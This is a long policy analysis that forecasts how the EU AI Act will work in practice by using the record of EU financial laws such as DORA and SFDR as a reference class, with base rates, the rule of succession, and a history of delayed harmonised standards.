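# Forecasting how the EU AI Act will work in practice from the record of EU financial regulation

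## How the AI Act and EU financial laws are built

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the large models that many of them run on according to their capabilities. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start to bind firms in stages, each on its application date. The application date for the most demanding duties, which cover "high-risk" systems, is still about a year away at the earliest, so nobody can yet measure what those duties achieve.

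EU financial regulation has a much longer record than the AI Act. The financial crisis that began in 2007 exposed weak rules and large gaps in what supervisors knew. The EU responded with more than 40 new financial laws, according to the European Commission's *Fitness Check of EU Supervisory Reporting Requirements* (2019). Many have applied long enough that researchers and EU bodies have studied their results. The same institutions passed these laws and the AI Act, and in both fields they left much of the detail for later. The financial record is therefore an obvious basis for a forecast, though its value depends on how similarly the two kinds of law are built.

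### The layers of a financial law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then negotiate and adopt the text. These laws take two main forms. A regulation binds people and firms directly, while a directive instructs each member state to pass its own law on the subject, within limits (Kaminski and Selbst, *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*).

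In finance, lawyers divide EU rules into three levels. Level 1 is the text that Parliament and Council adopt, which sets out in general terms who must do what. Level 2 contains the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under that text, and Level 3 is guidance, which is not legislation. For example, Level 1 requires the parties to a derivative (a contract whose value follows that of something else, such as an interest rate) to report it to a registered database. Level 2 specifies the data fields, formats and codes, which a bank needs to build its reporting software.

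Three public agencies, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), draft most of this technical detail: the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). They began work in 2011. The Level 1 act sets out which points an agency must specify and by what date. The agency, whose board consists of the heads of the national supervisors, publishes a draft for comment, revises it and sends it to the Commission. Once the Commission adopts the draft, it becomes a technical standard, which is binding EU law. Parliament and Council can still object to the weightier kind, called regulatory technical standards. The Commission also writes some Level 2 rules itself, often on an ESA's advice.

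The ESAs then give guidance through guidelines and published answers to firms' questions. A national supervisor may decline to follow a guideline, but it must say so and give its reasons.

National authorities, such as BaFin in Germany and the AMF in France, do most of the day-to-day supervision. But ESMA directly supervises credit rating agencies and the databases that collect derivatives reports, and the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area.

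Seven financial laws are most relevant to the comparison with AI. The year given for each is when it was adopted, and firms usually had to comply some years later.

- Solvency II (2009) sets how much capital insurers must hold against their risks.
- EMIR, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (2012), makes derivatives markets safer by requiring firms to report their contracts and to settle the standard ones through central clearing houses.
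- MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (2014), governs trading in securities and the firms that sell them to investors.
- PRIIPs, the regulation on packaged retail and insurance-based investment products (2014), gives small investors a short standard document on the costs and risks of a product.
- SFDR, the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (2019), requires fund managers and advisers to disclose how they treat environmental and social matters.
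- DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (2022), obliges financial firms to prepare for IT failures and cyberattacks.
- MiCA, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (2023), brings issuers of crypto-assets and the firms that trade or hold them under EU supervision.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act follows the model of EU product safety law, which covers products such as toys and medical devices. Most duties fall on the "provider", the firm that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, with lighter duties for the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system in its work. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts systems into four levels of risk, and the great majority are at the lowest level, which carries few or no duties.

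The top tier consists of nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Parliament and Council added the ninth in 2026, which covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first applies to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. If such a product already needs a check by an outside body, an AI system is high-risk when it is the product itself or a safety component of it. The second applies to AI systems used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and biometric identification.

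Under the amended AI Act, a provider can conclude that its own system is not high-risk even though Annex III covers it, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text with the changes marked. The provider must write down its reasoning and register the system, and it cannot use this exemption if the system profiles people. The firm that would bear the heaviest duties therefore makes the first judgment about whether they apply.

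A provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process, control the quality of its data, keep logs and technical documents, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements through a conformity assessment. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can need an outside assessor, and providers of the others do the assessment themselves.

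Transparency duties apply to a wider group. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, deepfakes must be labelled, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT or Gemini. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this chapter, and Kaminski and Selbst point out that it departs from the product-safety design. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and chemical incidents, cyber offence and loss of control as examples.

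### Who supervises it, and from when

The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. It is part of the Commission, not a separate legal entity. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models for testing, order corrective measures, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

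Three types of authority supervise AI systems, as opposed to models. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise most of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that EU institutions use. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

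The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026) amended the AI Act to extend the Office's supervision to cases where the model and the system come from two companies in the same group. National authorities still supervise several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and AI systems from financial institutions. A bank's national financial supervisor will therefore generally enforce the AI Act for the bank's credit-scoring system.

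The same amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Application date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; enforcement begins |
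| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition; marking duty for generative systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in Annex I products |

The last two dates apply to fewer systems than they appear to. A provider that has put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Machinery also no longer falls under the main regime. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

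### How the Act's detail gets filled in

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk until the remainder is "judged to be acceptable", and Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative". Neither sets a threshold. A company that sells software for sorting job applications has to work out which population its data should represent, how closely, and how to prove it.

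Harmonised standards are supposed to answer such questions. A harmonised standard is a voluntary technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. For the AI Act the bodies are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations that EU law recognises and governs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the steps. The Commission's request covers ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards with experts from industry, academia and civil society, who join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. When a standard is finished, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

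That citation creates a presumption of conformity. The law assumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. A provider may show compliance in another way, but it then loses this protection. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated implementation timeline. If standards fail to arrive or fall short, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications".

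Codes of practice serve a similar purpose for general-purpose models and for the marking of generated content. Firms sign them voluntarily, and a model provider may cite a code that the Commission has found adequate as evidence of its compliance. More than 180 organisations had signed the code on generated content by early August 2026. But a code gives no presumption of conformity, which for models only a harmonised standard could provide. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write such a standard.

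The Commission also issues guidelines, which explain how it reads the law. It has published guidelines on the prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system, and on 20 July 2026 it announced another set on transparency obligations (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Guidelines do not bind firms or courts, but a firm that departs from them takes a risk because the Commission is also an enforcer.

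### Matching the layers

At Level 1, the AI Act and EU financial laws have nearly identical structures. The same three institutions made them by the same procedure. The AI Act is a regulation, as are EMIR, PRIIPs, SFDR, DORA and MiCA. Solvency II and MiFID II are directives, so they also needed national laws.

Commission guidelines under the AI Act have roughly the same standing as ESA guidelines in finance. However, national supervisors vote on ESA guidelines, whereas the Commission writes its own and only consults the board of member-state representatives that the AI Act set up.

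Supervision under the AI Act partly resembles financial supervision. National authorities do most of the supervising in both fields, so the financial evidence on uneven supervision should be useful for most high-risk systems. It is less useful for general-purpose models, because the AI Office has exclusive power over the largest developers of these models. The closest financial equivalents to the AI Office are the European Central Bank, which directly supervises big banks, and ESMA in the few areas it supervises directly.

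The AI Act differs most from EU financial laws at Level 2, where most of the practical content of a law sits. The Act does have some binding secondary rules, but they mainly determine which systems the duties apply to. The Commission can add uses to Annex III or remove them, and by August 2027 it must specify where an existing product law already protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act. The Act relies on harmonised standards for how to meet the duties on a high-risk system. Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a softer body of technical standards.

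In finance, public agencies draft the detailed rules, which are binding law. Under the AI Act, the detail for high-risk systems comes from voluntary standards written by private bodies. A bank that departs from a technical standard breaks the law, while an AI provider can lawfully depart from a harmonised standard but must then persuade the authority by other means that it complies. The Commission also has different powers over the drafters. If an ESA misses its deadline, the Commission can set a new one and eventually adopt the rule without the agency's draft. If CEN and CENELEC are late, it can extend the deadline, keep asking, or write common specifications from scratch.

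## Turning past rollouts into a forecast

The AI Act resembles EU financial laws closely in some layers and only loosely in others, so a forecast needs to use the financial record without assuming that the Act will repeat it. Reference class forecasting is a way to do this. The forecaster chooses a set of past cases they consider comparable to the new one (the reference class), counts how often an outcome occurred in that set (the base rate), and then adjusts for how the new case differs.

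### The outside view

The method grew out of research on planning. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people underestimate the time their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Planners picture the steps of their own project, which Kahneman called the inside view, and neglect the outside view, which is how similar projects turned out.

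Kahneman had made this mistake himself, on a team that was writing a school curriculum. All the members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months, including an expert on curricula who already knew how similar teams had done. The expert then recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The work took eight years.

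Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies overruns in large building projects, uses the curriculum story to introduce a three-step procedure in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013). The planner chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the spread of their results, and finds where the new project belongs in it. In the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the last step means asking whether the project is more or less risky than the rest of its class.

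Flyvbjerg reports that the method is more accurate than conventional forecasting. But its record comes mainly from construction, where cost overruns are easy to verify. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that the outside view can also miss outcomes beyond all precedent. That weakness matters most for the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, because no EU financial law has regulated anything like them.

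*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes how bad forecasts can come from optimism or from planners who misstate costs and benefits under political or organisational pressure. Something similar may happen with laws, because an application date is partly an estimate of when firms and authorities will be ready and partly a political signal, which gives lawmakers a reason to set it early. A base rate helps against both optimism and misstatement because it starts from what happened rather than what anyone promised. It is also useful to critics, since people tend to overestimate how long other people's tasks will take.

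### Forecasting from the text alone

The usual alternative is to read the law and predict from its duties, dates and penalties. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that Parliament and Council have since moved that date to 2 December 2027. Their amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, six days before the old date. Someone working only from the original text would have been almost certain of the August 2026 date. This is one case, picked with hindsight, so it can't settle which method is better.

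In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) used an analysis of the AI market and case studies of EU rules on data protection, product liability and product safety to forecast whether the Act would spread beyond the EU. They concluded that parts of it probably would, because some companies would sell the EU version of a product everywhere and some countries would copy the rules.

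Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argued instead from the nature of AI, which he said brings more basic uncertainty than earlier digital technologies did, and from the Act's contents, which he described as procedural and open-ended. He therefore expected a more limited influence, with regulators in different countries learning from one another. Neither forecast included a probability, so they can't be scored against each other.

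No published study appears to use the EU's experience with financial laws to forecast how the AI Act will work. Siegmann and Anderljung used the most similar method, but they drew on other laws and asked a different question.

The Act's text is still the main source for adjusting the base rate. A forecaster needs it to see, for example, that the Act relies on voluntary standards where finance has binding ones. The text also affects the choice of reference class, because the Act is an EU regulation, a digital law, a product safety law and a law that leaves its detail for later, and each description groups it with different cases that have a different base rate. A narrow class has closer matches but fewer of them. Finance offers a fairly large class with a long record, but that doesn't settle whether it is the right one.

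### From a count to a probability

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3 of 8 past laws ran into a certain problem. The simplest estimate of the chance that the next law will too is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. This method fails at the extremes. If all 8 laws had run into the problem, it would give 100 percent, which eight cases can't justify.

The rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, corrects for this. If an outcome occurred in k of n cases, the probability that it occurs in the next one is:

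(k + 1) / (n + 2)

For 3 of 8 this is 4/10, or 0.40. For 8 of 8 it is 0.90, and for 0 of 8 it is 0.10.

The formula assumes that, before looking at any cases, the forecaster treats every value of p, the problem's true rate, from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After seeing the problem in k of n cases, the forecaster weights each value of p in proportion to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), which measures how well that value explains the count. The weighted average of p is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the rate the record would show with two imaginary cases added, one with the problem and one without.

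Eight cases leave p very uncertain. By these weights, after seeing the problem in 3 of 8 cases, there is a 90 percent chance that p lies between 0.17 and 0.66, so the problem might affect one law in six or two in three. With ten times as many cases and the same proportion, 30 of 80, the range narrows to between 0.29 and 0.47.

For a single yes-or-no question, the forecaster still gives one number, here 40 percent. The wider the range, the more that number should move with new evidence. One more law with the problem raises the estimate from 40 to 45 percent if the record was 3 of 8, but only from 37.8 to 38.6 percent if it was 30 of 80.

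The assumption about p is optional and sometimes unsuitable. With no past cases, the formula gives 50 percent, which is far too high for something rare, such as a fine at the legal maximum. A forecaster with good reason to think an event is rare should start lower and give the reason.

### Laws from the same years

The formula treats each case as independent evidence, like separate coin tosses, but EU financial laws are not independent. The same Commission department proposed most of them, the same Parliament committee and ministers negotiated them, and the same three agencies wrote the technical standards, often for several laws at once. If ESMA is short of staff one year, every law that depends on it may run late, and the formula would count those delays as separate evidence even though they have one cause.

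Statisticians handle this by working out an effective number of cases. If r is the correlation between any two cases, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for cases that always turn out alike, then:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nobody knows r for EU laws, so this example uses 0.29. Eight laws then carry about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. At the same frequency, 3 of 8 becomes about 1 of 2.6, and the rule of succession gives 0.43. The estimate has hardly changed, but the 90 percent range now runs from 0.11 to 0.79.

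With r at 0.29, even an unlimited number of laws of the same kind would give no more information than about 3.4 independent cases. More varied laws, such as those from different decades or written by different institutions, would help more. EMIR, MiFID II and PRIIPs date from 2012 to 2014, while SFDR, DORA and MiCA date from 2019 to 2023, so the six laws may be closer to two independent cases than six. The later group deserves somewhat more weight because it is closer in time to the AI Act.

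### How the choice of cases skews the count

Researchers prefer to study laws that went wrong, which can greatly inflate a base rate. Suppose that 10 of 40 financial laws had serious trouble, a true rate of 25 percent, and that researchers studied 8 of the troubled laws but only 6 of the 30 others. The published studies would then show trouble in 8 of 14 laws, or 57 percent. Forecasters can avoid this by starting from a list of laws rather than a list of studies, and counting any unstudied law as unknown. A short list of prominent laws, such as the seven from Solvency II to MiCA, can be distorted in the same way, because trouble helps make a law prominent.

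The evaluators may also have a stake in the result. The Commission often evaluates laws that it proposed, and the ESAs review rules that they drafted, so both may be too kind to their own work. But a Commission that wants to amend a law benefits from an evaluation that finds fault with it. These motives do little to distort facts that outsiders can check, such as the date on which the Commission adopted a standard, but they can badly distort judgments about whether a law made markets safer. Base rates for effects therefore deserve less trust than base rates for delays.

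Hindsight is harder to remove. Anyone who compiles a list of postponed laws today knows that the AI Act's own dates moved in 2026, so other postponed laws will come to mind first. Forecasters can just as easily bend the definition of the outcome. "Postponed" could mean any change to any date, or only a delay of at least a year for the main duties, and the two definitions can produce very different counts from the same laws. Forecasters can reduce both problems by fixing the list and the definition before they count, but they can't undo what they already know.

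### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them occur. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If half of all laws run late, someone who gives every law a 50 percent chance of running late is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which laws are more likely to be late.

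The Brier score also rewards forecasts that tell cases apart. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. Some forecasting sites add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.

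Three public forecasts about the AI Act illustrate the scoring. In *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (Metaculus, 2023), 33 users of the forecasting site gave a 62 percent chance that Parliament would do so before 16 June 2023. It did, so the score is (0.62 − 1)², or 0.144. In *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (Good Judgment Open, 2023), 40 forecasters gave a 16 percent chance that the Act would appear in the Official Journal before 25 May 2024. It appeared in July, so the score is 0.026. In *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), 92 forecasters ended at 99 percent. The Act does regulate these models, under the name "general-purpose AI models", so the score is 0.0001.

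These are closing forecasts, and much of the uncertainty has often gone by the time a question closes, so the average of 0.057 may be less impressive than it looks. The Metaculus question on the mandate was open for only 13 days.

### Earlier forecasts about the Act

The same flaw affects the best-known forecast of when the Act would pass. PhilippSchoenegger (2021) posted *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* on Metaculus on 21 December 2021. The final community forecast, from 55 people, was 30 May 2024, nine days after the Council adopted the Act. Parliament had already approved the text in March, so coming that close was not difficult.

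A fairer test would use the forecast from a fixed early point, such as a quarter of the way from the question's opening to the event. Here that point fell in late July 2022, and the closing figure doesn't show what the crowd expected then. The nearest substitute is a forecast by the researchers Siegmann and Anderljung, who wrote in August 2022 that Parliament and Council might need another one to two years to finalise the Act. The Council voted 21 months later, towards the late end of their range.

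No public market or survey appears to have put a probability on the delay of the high-risk duties, though that would have been a more useful test. People did anticipate the delay. In August, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* that companies were in limbo and could expect a decision no earlier than September. Dated probabilities from that summer would have shown whether forecasters could predict how the EU changes its own timetable.

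Surveys have asked vaguer questions about the Act's effects. In spring 2024, the Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago polled a panel of prominent European economists for *AI + EU = ?*, and 49 percent were uncertain whether the Act would put European technology firms at a substantial disadvantage. That figure gives more weight to economists who felt more confident. Without the weighting, 31 percent were undecided and 35 percent gave no answer, according to ANSA's *Experts uncertain about impact of AI Act on EU tech firms* (2024).

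More economists agreed than disagreed that the Act, "by providing a clear set of rules", would help research and innovation. But Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin told the Kent A. Clark Center, "It's not evident that the rules are yet clear." His objection still holds, since few of the harmonised standards exist.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts over two rounds in mid-2024 for *Governing rapid technological change*. Of those who answered, 34 percent thought it likely or very likely that the Act's risk-based approach would prove future-proof, and 43 percent were neutral. Only 19 percent thought EU regulation was likely to hinder innovation, but just 2 of the 22 first-round participants came from industry. The panel agreed more on what success would depend on, with 12 of 18 giving the highest importance to adequate resources for the AI Office and national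 authorities.

A Brier score can't be calculated for either survey, because "likely" may mean 55 percent to one expert and 90 percent to another, and the economists had no date by which the disadvantage had to appear and no test of whether it was substantial.

A forecast of enforcement depends heavily on what counts as enforcement. In May 2026, *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, stood at 63 percent for formal action against a leading AI developer by the end of that year. A formal request for information is enough under the market's rules, so the 63 percent is not a forecast of fines. The market was also small, so a few bets could have moved the price.

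### The form of the forecasts

The AI Act forecasts in the following sections are new estimates, not results from the cited literature. Each has four parts:

- **Question.** It has a closing date and a resolution test, meaning a public document or register that will settle the answer.
- **Base rate.** It appears as a count, such as 3 of 8, with the estimate from the rule of succession. Where the cases are few or closely related, the forecast is less firm than the count suggests.
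- **Adjustments.** Each has a reason and a size in percentage points.
- **Probability.** This is a single number for the question as worded.

In an invented example, the question is whether any national authority will fine a firm under a new law within two years of its application date, judged by the authorities' published decisions. Fines came that quickly under 3 of 8 earlier laws, so the forecast starts at about 40 percent. The authorities have fewer staff than they had for the earlier laws, which takes off 10 points. One of them has already opened an investigation, which adds 5 and brings the forecast to 35 percent.

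Adjustments can reintroduce the inside view, so they should be modest unless the evidence is strong. They must also reflect a real difference between the AI Act and the reference class. If the authorities were just as short of staff under the earlier laws, the 40 percent already reflects the shortage, and subtracting 10 points for it would count it twice.

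## Detailed rules that arrive late

A firm can't prepare properly for a duty until it knows the detailed rule behind it. A simple measure of lateness is therefore the time firms have once the rule is final:

preparation time = application date − date the detailed rule became final

A technical standard becomes final when it appears in the Official Journal. A harmonised standard is treated as final when the Commission cites it, because the presumption of conformity starts then, although firms can buy and read the text some months earlier. Subtracting the date the standard became final from the date the duty applied gives a negative result if the duty bound firms before the detail was final.

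A missed drafting deadline doesn't always shorten the preparation time. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act reached the Official Journal almost 18 months after the original deadline, but providers still have more than 13 months to prepare for it because Parliament and Council postponed the application date.

Firms can also have too little time when drafters meet their deadlines. Under the EU's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, so firms will have three months with the guidance if the Commission publishes it on the deadline, and less if it is late.

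### Why financial rules run late

EU financial laws passed between 2019 and 2024 gave the European Commission about 430 mandates for Level 2 measures, according to its *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025). That is about one every four days. The figure measures the workload, not how often the measures were late, but one standard under DORA, the law on IT failures and cyberattacks, shows how delays build up.

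The standard on subcontracting specifies what a bank has to assess when an IT supplier passes work that supports one of the bank's critical functions to another company. The ESAs sent their draft to the Commission on 17 July 2024, six months before DORA applied. The Commission rejected it on 21 January 2025, four days after firms had to comply, according to Bird & Bird's *European Commission rejects DORA RTS on Subcontracting*. The Commission adopted a revised version on 24 March. It appeared in the Official Journal on 2 July and entered into force on 22 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 supplementing DORA* (2025). The final text was therefore published about five and a half months after firms had to comply with DORA.

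The standard took 370 days to go from first draft to entry into force. The Commission's first review took 188 of those days, and the rejection and revision took 62. The remaining 120 covered Parliament and Council's objection period, publication, and the usual 20-day wait before a new rule takes effect. Even if the Commission had accepted the first draft on the day it rejected it, and the later steps had taken just as long, the standard would have taken effect in late May 2025, four months after the application date.

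Legislators cause part of this problem. They usually set both the application date and the drafting deadlines in the Level 1 law, before anyone has tried to write the detailed rules, so they have little basis for judging how long the drafting will take. A late application date is also politically awkward for a law that is supposed to fix an urgent problem.

Legislators also leave questions unsettled, because a general phrase in Level 1 lets them agree, and the agency that drafts Level 2 then has to choose a meaning. In the DORA case, the ESAs had included an article on the chain of subcontractors behind an IT supplier. The Commission replied that the subject was outside the mandate in Article 30(5) of DORA and that the article had to be removed, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA* (2025). Bird & Bird's *Final RTS on Subcontracting under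 DORA has been published* reports that the ESAs proposed no further changes and urged the Commission to finish quickly. Any bank that had prepared from the July draft had worked towards a requirement that the final text dropped.

Another DORA standard, besides the one on subcontracting, was also late. Regulation Tomorrow reports that it appeared in the Official Journal on 18 June 2025, five months after DORA began to apply.

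In October 2025 the Commission told the ESAs and the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority that it would not adopt 115 "non-essential" Level 2 acts before 1 October 2027. It argued that so many acts raise compliance costs and take up much of Parliament's and the Council's time. Where Level 1 sets a legal deadline for one of these acts, the Commission plans to propose changing or deleting the mandate. The Commission drew its list from the whole body of EU financial law, including older laws, so the 115 are not simply a quarter of the 430.

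The law firm CMS lists the shelved acts by law in *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2*. Solvency II has the most, with 24, and ten are revisions of SFDR's standards. Some of the missing rules will matter to firms. For example, a fund that makes loans must now normally be closed-ended, meaning investors can't withdraw their money on request. One of the shelved standards would have specified when such a fund may be open-ended. CMS warns that without it, national regulators may apply different conditions.

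The decision is evidence that the EU writes more mandates than it can handle, and that the Commission can tolerate leaving some of them unfulfilled. It is weaker evidence that firms can tolerate this, since the Commission itself decided which acts were essential.

### SFDR and the funds that changed category

SFDR, the law on sustainability disclosures by fund managers, applied from March 2021, but its technical standards applied only from 1 January 2023. For almost 22 months, managers waiting for the standards worked from the Level 1 text and whatever guidance the authorities gave.

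During that time, fund managers had to decide for themselves which article of the law covered each fund. Article 9 covers funds whose objective is sustainable investment, Article 8 covers funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and other funds fall under Article 6. Investors soon treated the article numbers as quality labels, but the law was unclear about what counted as a sustainable investment and how much of it an Article 9 fund had to hold.

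The fund research company Morningstar tracked the changes of category. Most of the figures below come from its *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q2 2022* and the editions of the same review for Q4 2022, Q1 2023 and Q4 2023. The Q3 2022 figures are Morningstar's count as reported in Investment Officer's *Inflows for Impact funds in Q3 as ESG funds bleed 28.7 bln*.

| Period | Funds that changed category | Moves from Article 9 down to Article 8 |
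|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | over 700 | 16 |
| Q3 2022 | over 380 | 41 |
| Q4 2022 | about 420 | 307 |
| Q1 2023 | close to 300 | about 12 |
| Q4 2023 | 256 | 4 |

Most changes in the other quarters were upgrades from Article 6 to Article 8. The 307 downgrades from Article 9 in late 2022 involved €175 billion, or 40 percent of all the money in those funds. New investment in Article 9 funds fell to €5.1 billion that quarter, the lowest on record, and Morningstar attributed the fall partly to the downgrades.

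The timing suggests that the standards caused the wave. Kenway writes in *Passives' Article 9 market share shrinks in Q4 shake-up* that managers were preparing for the 1 January 2023 deadline, when they had to disclose more about each fund. A manager who had called a fund sustainable on a generous reading of the rules would soon have to support that claim in a standard format.

However, guidance was also changing at the time. In summer 2022 ESMA clarified an earlier Commission answer, specifying that Article 9 funds should hold only sustainable investments, apart from cash and assets used for hedging. Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds Q3 2023* attributes around 350 downgrades from Article 9 to that clarification. In April 2023 the Commission said there would be no minimum requirements for sustainable investments, and Morningstar thought some funds might return to Article 9.

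The two causes acted together, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. In both, managers chose a category before the authorities had settled what it meant. SFDR is therefore a useful warning for the AI Act, where a provider can also judge for itself that a system listed in Annex III isn't high-risk. A company that sells software for screening job applicants might conclude in early 2027 that its tool does only a narrow procedural task, tell its customers so, and have to reverse that conclusion when clearer guidance arrives.

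### The AI Act's missing standards

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025. An early start made sense, but the drafters had to work from the Commission's proposal while Parliament and Council were still changing it. In September 2024 the two bodies reported "significant delays", according to the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025).

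In April 2025 the standards bodies expected to finish in 2026, according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). Two months later the Commission replaced its request, partly to match the final Act, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. That gave the drafters 69 days for work they had already said would run into 2026. Predictably, they missed this deadline too.

The Commission said more time was needed because the subject was "technically complex and novel". Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that the committee is slow to agree because it is one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation. Smith also notes that the Commission wants standards on points where no accepted practice exists. These causes resemble the causes of late rules in finance. Parliament and Council left a committee to decide what "acceptable" risk means.

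In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets a new target of the last quarter of 2026 and asks for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also allowed drafts to skip the formal vote that is normally the last step.

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was the first to complete the process. It sets out how a provider should organise the processes behind its systems, such as documentation and change control. Its public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft failed the vote and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence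 standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN and CENELEC held a five-day meeting to settle disputes, followed by a second vote, and adopted the standard on 12 July. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The preparation time was minus 73 days measured against the original application date of 2 August 2026, and is 414 days against the new date of 2 December 2027. The delay was the same in both cases, and there is now ample time to prepare only because the EU moved the date.

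The other standards are further behind. In Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's standards office still listed those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, datasets and conformity assessment as drafts in July 2026, and they were still unfinished in October. According to CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the logging draft entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date of 12 February 2025. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the cybersecurity draft entered on 7 May 2026, about eight months after its due date.

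Providers also need time to implement a standard after it is published. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, estimates that implementing a single standard takes 6 to 12 months. According to the summary, most standards were expected by the end of 2025 or early 2026, which would have left firms at most eight months before August 2026. CEN and CENELEC were then planning about 35 documents. The study therefore recommended at least 12 more months.

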